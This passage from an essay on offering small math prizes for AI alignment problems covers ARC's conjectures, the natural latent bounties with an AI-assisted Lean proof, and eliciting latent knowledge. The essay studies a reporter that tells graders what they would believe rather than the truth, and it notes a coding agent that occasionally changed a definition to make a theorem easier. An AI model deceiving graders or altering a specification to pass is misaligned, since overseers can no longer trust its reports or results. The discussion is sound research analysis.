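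Even with perfect wording, the conjecture would be awkward to put a bounty on. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. A sponsor who offered $500 for a proof or disproof might then only ever pay for a disproof. The sponsor could instead pay for a convincing candidate for V, but someone would have to judge how convincing it was. One reader of the post also objected that ARC should show that the conjecture implies the result ARC wants about neural networks, since the conjecture itself is only about circuits.

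ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in early 2025. In the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC said its belief in the conjecture was at least "partly load-bearing" for its agenda, but that it had not worked on the conjecture directly for a while. Others worked on it without a prize. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* also lists a paper by John Dunbar that uses wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture.

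ARC has moved towards a goal whose progress is easier to measure. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's attempt to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. In a later post, ARC credits this change with producing many concrete technical problems. ARC has also set up a contest with the company AIcrowd for better ways to estimate what random networks do, with at least $100,000 in prizes planned. Entrants compete to improve on ARC's algorithms, so even a modest improvement is useful.

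### Natural latents and a $500 offer

Wentworth and Lorell's bounties came from a different question, about latent variables, which a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Two agents might predict the same events equally well but use different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be sure that its latent variables can be expressed in terms of the other's. If one agent is a person and the other an AI system, the question is whether the person's concepts have counterparts inside the AI.

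Their answer relies on natural latents. Suppose somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 500. The first batch helps predict the second only because it gives information about the bias, so it doesn't help anyone who already knows the bias. Each batch also gives nearly as good an estimate of the bias as both together. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent over the two batches.

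The exact definition uses two measures of information, both in bits. I(A; B | C) is how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B when C is already known. H(A | B) is how much uncertainty about A remains once B is known. A latent Λ over observations X₁ and X₂ is natural to within an error ε if it satisfies either set of conditions below.

| Condition | Stochastic natural latent | Deterministic natural latent |
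|---|---|---|
| Λ accounts for the link between X₁ and X₂ | I(X₁; X₂ \| Λ) ≤ ε | I(X₁; X₂ \| Λ) ≤ ε |
| X₁ is enough to learn about Λ | I(X₂; Λ \| X₁) ≤ ε | H(Λ \| X₁) ≤ ε |
| X₂ is enough to learn about Λ | I(X₁; Λ \| X₂) ≤ ε | H(Λ \| X₂) ≤ ε |

The deterministic conditions are stricter. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that they require almost no uncertainty about Λ to remain. The coin's exact bias fails this test, because 500 tosses usually determine it only to within about four percentage points. Rounding the bias to the nearest 20 points makes it much easier to determine, but it also throws away information, so the first batch again helps to predict the second.

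On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with error of roughly ε. They would accept 2ε or 3ε, but reserved judgement on anything much larger. Unlike ARC and, in most cases, Erdős, they did not promise the same sum for a disproof. They might pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar result.

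The conjecture is easy when the errors are exactly zero. The possible values of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks, and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent. Adding an unrelated coin toss to the label makes a stochastic natural latent, but removing the toss restores the deterministic one. With small errors, the blocks are no longer cleanly separated, and there may be no obvious place to divide them.

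Deterministic latents are easier to reason about than stochastic ones, but in 2025 they seemed to cover fewer cases. Wentworth and Lorell wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) that a proof would let them abandon stochastic latents almost entirely and remove the weakest parts of an earlier paper.

### A wrong proof from the sponsors, then a right one with AI

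That post, from 22 August 2025, contained the pair's own proof and closed the bounty. Despite offering $500, they had spent most of the previous four months working on the problem themselves, and said that it had been holding up their other work.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen were about to try for the bounty when the proof appeared. They decided to study it and see whether they could improve the result. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) recall that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. They spent several more days making sure the flaw was real.

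The flaw was in a theorem from Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The theorem replaced Λ with a new variable drawn at random according to what X₂ alone reveals about Λ. By construction, X₁ gives no information about the new variable beyond what X₂ gives. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had also proved a limit on the error in the other direction. Harwood and Gillen found cases that exceeded this limit, and with Lorell's help they strengthened these to show that the error could grow without limit. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, dates the discovery to mid-October, about eight weeks after the bounty closed. He proved a version of the theorem for a different measure of error, but did not repair the proof that depended on the original.

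This is the clearest sign that either of the sponsors' bounties influenced anyone's choice of problem, though the money can't have mattered much. Harwood and Gillen had started their project to get experience with proofs about natural latents, a British government research agency funded Harwood's part, and they kept working after the bounty closed. Finding the error was extremely useful to the sponsors, but they hadn't offered any money for that.

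Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture themselves. They searched by computer for cases where the three errors of the best deterministic latent added up to much more than those of the best stochastic one. The largest ratio they found between the two sums was about 1.82, when X₁ and X₂ each had two possible values. Searches with three possible values for each variable found nothing reliably worse. They also considered building a proof from three simple latents: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. But a reader showed why these are not enough in general. If two strings of 2k random bits share their first half and nothing else, the shared half is a perfect natural latent, but each of the three simple latents has an error of k bits.

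In January 2026 they guessed that an automated prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two. It took seven months. On 11 August Lorell announced a Lean proof that he had produced after about a month of experiments with large language models. It shows that there is a fixed number C such that, for any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values, some deterministic function f of them satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | f) + H(f | X₁) + H(f | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(X₂; Λ | X₁) + I(X₁; Λ | X₂)]

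for every latent Λ. Lorell's proof gives a C of 1,771. If each stochastic error is at most ε, the sum in brackets is at most 3ε, so the proof guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of no more than 5,313ε. For an ε of 0.001 bits, that allows more than five bits of error, which is useless for most small examples and far from the 2ε or 3ε in the offer. The proof does establish that C never has to grow with the size of the problem, which the failed proof had tried and failed to show.

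Other people quickly began improving it, mostly with AI. One used Anthropic's Claude Fable to reduce C to 698, and a later version reached 96, which guarantees errors of at most 288ε. Another person showed that C must be at least 1.948, slightly above what Harwood and Gillen's searches had suggested. Someone used GPT-5.6 to help prove a version for any number of observations. A reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5 to a stricter variant, in which the deterministic latent has to account for the link between X₁ and X₂ at least as well as the stochastic one. The person who proposed the variant agreed that it was false.

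The risk that Lean had checked the wrong statement was smaller here than in some of the Erdős cases. Another researcher had already written a formal statement of the conjecture independently and without AI. With a little connecting code, Lorell's proof also proved that version. People could therefore trust the result without trusting any of the models that helped produce it.

Lorell did not write the proof out in ordinary language because he considered it too ugly, and he admitted that he had not studied its inner workings carefully. The false proof of 2025 had seemed to explain why the conjecture was true, but the sponsors have so far not gained much insight from the correct one beyond the answer itself. Lorell still hopes for a shorter argument that would also show how to construct f.

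There is no sign that the $500 motivated this work, and Lorell was one of the two people offering it. One of the others who had tried to prove the conjecture was using AI capacity that would otherwise have expired at the end of the week. Another had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable in the background before giving up. Someone who worked on extending the result found it a fun challenge but did not think it especially important for the wider research programme. This suggests that a short, exact question can attract attempts with AI when they require little of people, even if the prize is small or its status unclear.

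### A counterexample to the other conjecture

Wentworth and Lorell's other bounty, from 6 May 2025, concerned variables they call redunds. A redund is any variable Γ that meets the last two stochastic conditions in the table, so that either X₁ or X₂ alone gives nearly as much information about Γ as both together. Γ does not have to account for the link between X₁ and X₂. If two newspapers both report the score of a match, the score is a redund over the two papers.

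The pair conjectured that there is always a maximal redund Ω, which captures nearly everything that any other redund reveals about X₁ and X₂. This means I(X₁, X₂; Γ | Ω) must be small for every redund Γ. They also wanted X₁ and X₂ to almost fully determine Ω, so that H(Ω | X₁, X₂) is small too. All these errors should be small multiples of the error permitted for Γ. A strong enough proof would also have settled the question about natural latents, so a solver could have won both $500 prizes. The pair said they might divide the money among people who posted important intermediate steps, which gave solvers a reason to share unfinished work.

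When the errors are exactly zero, a maximal redund is easy to find. One can draw a point for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, and join two points if their values can occur together. The probability that a redund takes a given value must then be constant within each connected part of the drawing, so the label of the connected part contains everything a redund can reveal.

Small errors cause trouble because a maximal redund must capture many redunds at once, and their errors can add up. One reader sketched this objection in 2025 with an example of many independent copies of a noisy pair of coins. A single coin could count as a redund, but a variable that captured them all would accumulate an error from every copy.

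Grisha Pochuev later posted a cleaner counterexample. Let X₁ be a string of n random bits, and let X₂ be a copy of it that is completely blank with a small probability ε. Any single bit of the string is a redund with an error of at most ε, because X₁ reveals something extra about it only when X₂ is blank. A maximal redund therefore has to carry almost all n bits. It can't drop them whenever X₂ is blank, because it would then reveal whether X₂ was blank, which X₁ does not show. But if it keeps them, then whenever X₂ is blank, X₁ reveals a number of bits proportional to n that X₂ does not. The error is therefore proportional to nε, which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε for long enough strings.

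The counterexample rules out the form of the conjecture the sponsors wanted, the one with fixed multiples. A version whose error may grow with the number of bits could still be true. Pochuev asked the sponsors to assess the argument under their terms for counterexamples, so the offer evidently still mattered to at least one solver. Those terms let the sponsors decide how much to pay, and to do that they must judge whether a weaker conjecture would still be useful to them. Erdős usually offered the same amount for a proof or a disproof, which would have avoided that discussion.

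### Four questions from two sponsors

The table gives the outcome of each bounty.

| Question | Offer | Result | Payments announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix completion (two questions) | $5,000 each, for an algorithm or a hardness proof | Algorithms with a weaker guarantee, after the deadline | $1,500 for partial work |
| Deterministic natural latents | $500 for a proof, possibly less for a counterexample | Proof with AI, but with a large constant | None |
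| Maximal redunds | $500 for a proof, possibly less for a counterexample | Counterexample to the version with fixed multiples | None |

If one counts the natural latents and redund questions as answered, the success rate is two out of four. With so few cases, the true rate for similar bounties could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. Even that range assumes that the four cases are independent, which they are not, because each sponsor's two questions are closely related. The outcomes also depend on when people tried. Harwood and Gillen failed to find a proof in 2025, and Lorell produced one with AI the following summer, so a success rate from before then is little help in predicting the outcome of a bounty offered now.

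As with Erdős's prizes, there is no good comparison to show what effect the money had. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture drew follow-up work without any prize money, but it is a much broader question and ARC was already well known.

It is also too early to judge whether the answers are useful for alignment. ARC changed what it wanted from an estimator, and Lorell's theorem may simplify later work on natural latents. Both are effects on theory, and none of the accounts describes a developer who trained or tested an AI system differently as a result.

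These bounties are easy to study because the sponsors kept writing about them. ARC published its results even though nobody had solved either problem, and Wentworth and Lorell linked their failed proof to the later one. Someone who offers $500 in a forum post and gets no answer has little reason to write again. Alignment has no equivalent of Bloom's catalogue to keep such offers visible, so there could be many more unanswered bounties than these four cases suggest.

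## Which features of the Erdős case carry over to alignment

Four questions from two sponsors are too few to show whether small prizes work in alignment, so the case for offering more of them rests largely on an analogy with Erdős. His questions were exact, others could check the answers, there were plenty of able solvers, and he was known for asking good questions. Since his death, a public list has kept his questions visible, and other people have honored his prize offers. Alignment already has some of these features, and a sponsor could pay for some of the others.

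### Questions, solvers and a list

In January 2025, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* urged alignment researchers to agree on formal definitions and prepare 100 to 1,000 questions each, so that nobody would waste the first weeks after a strong AI prover appeared. That July, Kumar (2025) asked in *contributing to an open problems list* for problems to present at ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment theory. The work closest to Bloom's catalogue is Levine's *Math for AI safety* (September 2026), which sorts open questions by mathematical field so that a logician or a geometer can find the relevant ones quickly, and links to a public repository with more.

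Exact questions are therefore no longer scarce, but their quality is hard to judge. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Levine wrote that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing his survey. One very good mathematician chose most of the questions in Bloom's catalogue, and often asked them repeatedly over decades. Nobody has yet filtered Levine's repository in this way, though he invites readers to correct it.

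Finding solvers may be harder. The mathematician who started the LessWrong discussion reports that colleagues who once responded to talk of AI risk with "incredulous stares" now also ask what they should do. But one commenter thought many alignment problems were either ill-defined or intractable, partly because they involve proofs about programs, which are too varied to prove much about, and a working mathematician agreed. People who worked on Erdős's problems also shared a set of methods, and a technique from one problem often helped with another. Levine's questions draw on logic, causal inference, representation theory and algebraic geometry, and few people know more than one or two of these. This breadth may be less of an obstacle for an AI model, as the unit distance proof suggests.

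According to another comment, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, tried this kind of recruitment around 2012 to 2014, when it presented alignment as a mathematical problem and tried to break it into small pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. It later mostly gave up on finishing its technical agenda in time. Someone in the discussion asked whether such puzzles had ever recruited anybody or produced useful work. The natural latents bounty is only weak evidence that they can, because Harwood and Gillen were already interested in the subject.

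### Checking answers, and caring about them later

Machine checking carries over almost unchanged, because Lean checks a proof about AI agents the same way it checks any other. Writing the formal statement is riskier, because a statement about honest AI needs definitions of an agent, its environment, its beliefs and its training, and any of these can be subtly wrong. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that conjectures about integer sequences are relatively safe to formalise, since they generally involve only integers and elementary operations. Many Erdős problems are similar. Even for ordinary mathematics, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection, reports that contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements.

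Erdős's reputation is harder to reproduce. Someone who spent months on one of his questions knew that earlier ones had led to worthwhile mathematics. Alignment researchers cannot offer that assurance, because it is still unclear whether answering any of their questions has made an AI system safer.

In principle, a lasting payer is easy to arrange. The Combinatorics Foundation still honours Erdős's offers 30 years after his death, and an alignment sponsor could deposit the money with a similar body. But the sponsor may stop needing the answer. ARC relaxed its demands on estimators soon after its matrix contest, so it no longer depends on answers to the original questions. ARC itself seems likely to last. *Returning to ARC* announces a researcher's return to lead its theoretical programme and predicts that it will grow rapidly. An alignment bounty therefore probably needs an end date, unlike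 Erdős's prizes, whose questions could stay open for decades and still be worth answering.

### When the definitions are the hard part

A solution to an Erdős problem contributes to mathematics even if it has no other use, but an alignment conjecture is only worth solving if its definitions capture something about real AI systems. If they don't, a correct proof may be useless, or may make people less worried than they should be.

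One of Levine's questions shows how wide the gap can be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots cooperate, even though they seem to be stuck because each needs a proof about the other.

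The original argument lets the programs search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Levine therefore asks how many symbols the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem might need if the hypothesis has a proof of k symbols. A modest bound would show roughly how much searching two FairBots must do before they can cooperate.

A logician could settle this question without caring about AI, and Lean could check the answer. But the answer matters for alignment only if AI agents will one day make deals by proving theorems about each other's code. Levine notes that some researchers instead favour programs that simulate their opponents, because they consider them more robust. A proof of the bound would not show which kind of program to expect.

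Some people who have worked on alignment theory think the whole field has this problem. One of them, who posts as TsviBT, argues in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that alignment is "more of a philosophical / conceptual / mental-phenomenology problem" than a mathematical one. TsviBT also doubts that anyone can point outsiders to the parts that matter, but admits this could be a delusion. Another commenter gives an example from decision theory, where an agent may need to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists, so someone has to decide what properties it should have before anyone can prove anything about it.

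*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* is a mathematician's proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund to put alignment conjectures into Lean. The proposer has a reason to say the opposite, but also concedes that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system.

A contributor to *Why theorems*, a debate about the use of proofs in alignment, thinks formulating the right theorem is probably harder than proving it. The same person would be comfortable turning on an AI system that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, was true. Computers have checked an enormous number of cases, so people can be fairly confident in the conjecture without a proof. The valuable work would be showing that the system's safety depended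 only on the conjecture, and a bounty for proving the conjecture would not pay for that.

Mathematicians, too, often find definitions harder than proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem that he knew was true and would be straightforward to prove as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was finding a framework in which it was easy to express. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures how well AI solves problems, not how well it finds them, and quote Daniel Litt's remark that discovering a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. But Bessis could tell from the mathematics that his definitions worked, whereas definitions in alignment can fit together well and still describe no AI system that anyone will build.

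### What an exact statement can expose

Vague definitions are hard to criticise, which is the best argument for making them exact before anyone is sure they are right. ARC wrote its no-coincidence conjecture "so that we can at least ask whether or not it's true". The exact wording made it possible to see that a checker might satisfy an early version without explaining anything, a flaw nobody could have found in Gowers's informal principle.

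The same has happened in other fields. At the 2026 STOC conference, a team proposed that every polynomial of a certain kind could be built from simple local pieces without the coefficients growing too much. Jin (2026), in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, proved that the coefficients sometimes must grow exponentially. The core idea came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Anyone who had planned to build on the hypothesis now knows to look for a different one.

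Trying to formalise a question can also improve its original wording. According to *Formal Conjectures*, several people's efforts to write Erdős problem 978 in Lean led to a better wording of the problem. Periodic AI runs on the collection also either solve a problem or show that its statement needs revising. An alignment researcher could test a new definition the same way for a few hundred dollars, by asking a model both to prove and to disprove the conjecture. If either attempt succeeds within minutes, the wording is probably at fault.

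Stating a claim exactly makes it easier to see whether the claim is false, trivial or contradictory. It helps much less in seeing whether the claim is irrelevant, such as a sound theorem about programs that nobody will run. Someone has to compare the definitions with trained systems to find that out.

A sponsor can reduce the risk by writing down in advance what each answer would change, as Wentworth and Lorell partly did for natural latents. Erdős never had to explain what he would do with an answer. If an alignment sponsor can't name a decision that depends on the result, the question is probably not ready for a bounty.

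### What to pay for once AI can solve

A prize for a solution now pays partly for AI attempts, which cost a few hundred dollars each. If definitions are the harder part, it may make sense to reward good questions instead, though it would be safer to wait until an answer to the question has changed someone's plans. Models can write 100 pages of open problems, so a sponsor who offered $50 for each new one would soon receive more than anybody could read. A delayed reward would depend on a judge's opinion, as a committee's award does, and could take years to arrive.

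Writing a faithful formal statement is easier to pay for. Under the proposal on Manifund, a person would write the definitions and statements, along with small test lemmas to check their meaning, and leave most of the proofs to AI. A program would then check that each proof matched its statement. The proposer gives a good reason for dividing the work this way, having seen the coding agent Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The project asked for between $7,000 for two months and $30,000 for six, but its page shows no bids. It might later have offered bounties for Lean proofs.

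A sponsor could also pay people to find errors in statements. At $50 each, the 291 faults in Google DeepMind's collection would have cost $14,550, about as much as 29 of Erdős's $500 prizes. Such errors can affect prominent results. Liu recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Critics disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

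Much of the work around AI proofs already goes into tasks other than solving. On the public wiki of AI work on Erdős problems, *From Solvers to Research* counted more entries for formalisation, for collaboration between people and AI, and for literature searches than for AI working alone. Explaining proofs is another such task, and it has become harder. According to Liu, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came as a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. The proof was valuable even without a readable argument, because mathematicians had long known what would follow if the hypothesis was true.

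An alignment sponsor will often want to know why an answer is correct as much as the answer itself, since the explanation may suggest how to build a safer system. Explaining a proof can also improve it, as when Alon and colleagues simplified the model's "unnecessarily subtle" argument about unit distances. A sponsor with $1,000 might reasonably spend half on the solution and half on an explanation that other researchers can use.

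### Does money favour what is easy to state?

Bounties reward work on questions that people can state briefly and whose answers they can judge clearly. The most important questions in alignment may not meet either condition. If researchers chose problems for the prizes, the field could produce many neat theorems without getting a better idea of what a safe system is.

People already work on questions like Erdős's without much help from money. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* examined a list of 50 open problems that people had solved with substantial use of AI and found that 14 were explicitly related to Erdős. Being publicly listed and easy to state probably mattered more than any prize. Quanta Magazine describes the unit distance problem as "both simple to explain and mathematically deep", and few alignment questions are both.

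Defenders of small prizes can reply that offering a few hundred dollars mostly shows interest in a problem. Erdős used his prizes this way, and Alexeev and Mixon quote the 1980 paper in which he called the $1,000 question about Sidon sets "one of my favourite recent conjectures". A sum too small to pay for a month of a researcher's time is unlikely to draw them away from more important work.

This is mostly right, but even a small prize redirects attention if it works as a signal. And $500 is no longer purely symbolic for someone who can buy an AI attempt at the problem for $300. The danger of diverting attention from conceptual work seems small while alignment has only a handful of such bounties, but it would grow if a large funder offered hundreds of them and supported little of that work.

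### Making a loose question exact

Money can also attract people to loosely stated questions, as ARC found with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* quotes the problem's original description, in which an AI system predicts what cameras will show if people carry out a plan. Some plans involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine when it isn't. The system may in some sense know about the tampering, and ARC wanted a way to train it to report such facts.

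A training method could produce a reporter that gives whatever answer a person watching the cameras would believe. If its graders are never fooled during training, this reporter gives the same answers as an honest one. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for training methods that would avoid producing such a reporter. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because an honest reporter distinguishes a safe diamond from a stolen one even when the camera shows the same picture. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could vary its answers at random.

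The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it overcame every counterexample ARC had listed. ARC was happy with the response but admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered. A sponsor with $500 could not run a contest like this, because reading the entries would cost far more than the prize.

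*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formulates the question mathematically. It represents the world as a network of variables that influence one another. Some are observable and others are latent, meaning hidden from the people asking the questions. The agent has its own model of the same variables. An answer is honest if it names the value that the agent considers most probable given its observations.

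They then consider a training method that depends only on behaviour and does not distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in training. If the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, the method may produce an agent that predicts the graders' verdicts instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the graders make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will be dishonest in this way.

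The exact version leaves out several parts of the original worry:

- It assumes that people and the AI system divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the agent had no counterpart to the thing in question.
- An agent that thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that the diamond is safe is honest if it answers "safe". The 49 per cent chance of theft disappears from the report.
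- The agents make perfect use of what they know, which no real system does.
- The theorem says that a dishonest agent may result, but not how often.

The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution must favour honest agents over equally successful dishonest ones, for example by using evidence from inside the network. Much of the result follows directly from the assumption that the method favours neither, but real training usually does favour some solutions over others.

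### A small example with an exact answer

An invented example shows how such a preference can decide whether a reporter is honest. A predictor has three internal signals about a diamond, each +1 for "present" or −1 for "gone", and the majority is always right. A fourth signal is +1 if the camera shows the diamond and −1 if it doesn't. The reporter receives the internal signals multiplied by a strength a and the camera signal multiplied by a strength b. It weights each signal, adds them up and answers "present" if the total is positive. During training the camera is never wrong.

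For a reporter this simple, standard training approaches the weights that separate the two answers by the widest margin for their size, which we can calculate exactly. Suppose a thief later takes the diamond but the camera still shows it. The total is then a positive multiple of b² − a² if all three internal signals indicate "gone", and of b² − a²/3 if only two do. The reporter exposes every theft only if a is more than √3 (about 1.73) times b. If the strengths are equal, the reporter follows the camera whenever the internal signals disagree, although it makes no training errors in either case.

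For any odd number n of internal signals, the threshold for a is √n·b. A sponsor might ask whether the same threshold is enough for a network with one hidden layer, which can combine signals in ways a weighted sum cannot. The conjecture would be that if a exceeds √n·b, the probability that the trained network exposes every theft approaches 1 as the hidden layer grows and the starting weights shrink. A proof would be a reason to test, in larger networks, whether stronger internal signals make reporters more honest, while a disproof would show that the rule fails with even one hidden layer.

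Answers to this question are easy to judge, but the question leaves out what made the original hard. It assumes that the sponsor knows which signals encode the truth, and a sponsor who knew that could read them directly without a reporter.

### Draft terms for the bounty

The terms below would cost the sponsor at most $2,000, because the reward for finding an earlier solution replaces the main prize.

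| What someone does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Finds a fault in the statement during the first 30 days | $100 each, for up to five faults |
| Proves or disproves the final statement | $500, the same for either |
| Finds an earlier solution in print | $200, and nobody receives the $500 |
| Makes partial progress | Up to $300 in total, at the judge's discretion |
| Writes the clearest explanation of the solution | $300 |
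| Shows that the question misses its purpose | $400 |

The draft conjecture already has a mistake, because it doesn't say whether the hidden layer grows first or the starting weights shrink first, and the answer could depend on the order. For 30 days, the sponsor would pay people for finding mistakes like this one and would correct the text. After that the wording would be final, and a proof would earn the full $500 even if it exploited a remaining mistake. The sponsor wrote the statement and should bear that risk, and solvers who pay for AI attempts need to know what they are trying to prove.

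An alignment bounty should pay the same for a disproof as for a proof, as Erdős's prizes usually did. The sponsor should also pose the conjecture as a question without predicting the answer, whereas Erdős did predict the answer to the unit distance problem.

The sponsor would wait 60 days before paying the $500 prize so that anyone could search the literature for an earlier solution. As under the Combinatorics Foundation's rules, an earlier published solution would rule out the prize. But whoever found it would receive $200, because such searches can take real work, as problem 707 showed.

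**Partial results.** A separate, limited sum lets the judge reward good progress without the difficulty that Graham faced over the happy ending problem.

Solvers could use any AI model and would receive the same amount as anyone else. They would have to disclose the model, the approximate cost and the number of failed attempts, to help the next sponsor set a price. The judge would accept a Lean proof of the final statement or a written proof of at most 15 pages. Anyone could compete for the explanation prize, including people who had no part in the solution.

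The $400 would go to the first person who showed that the answer misses the question's purpose by giving a misleading picture of trained networks. An experiment might do this by finding realistic reporters that pass the threshold and still report what a faked camera shows as true. This is the hardest prize to judge, so the sponsor should publish two or three invented entries beforehand and say which would win.

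**Payment.** A third party would hold the $2,000, and the sponsor would name a judge and a deputy. The offer would last two years, by which time the sponsor might be studying networks to which this question no longer applies.
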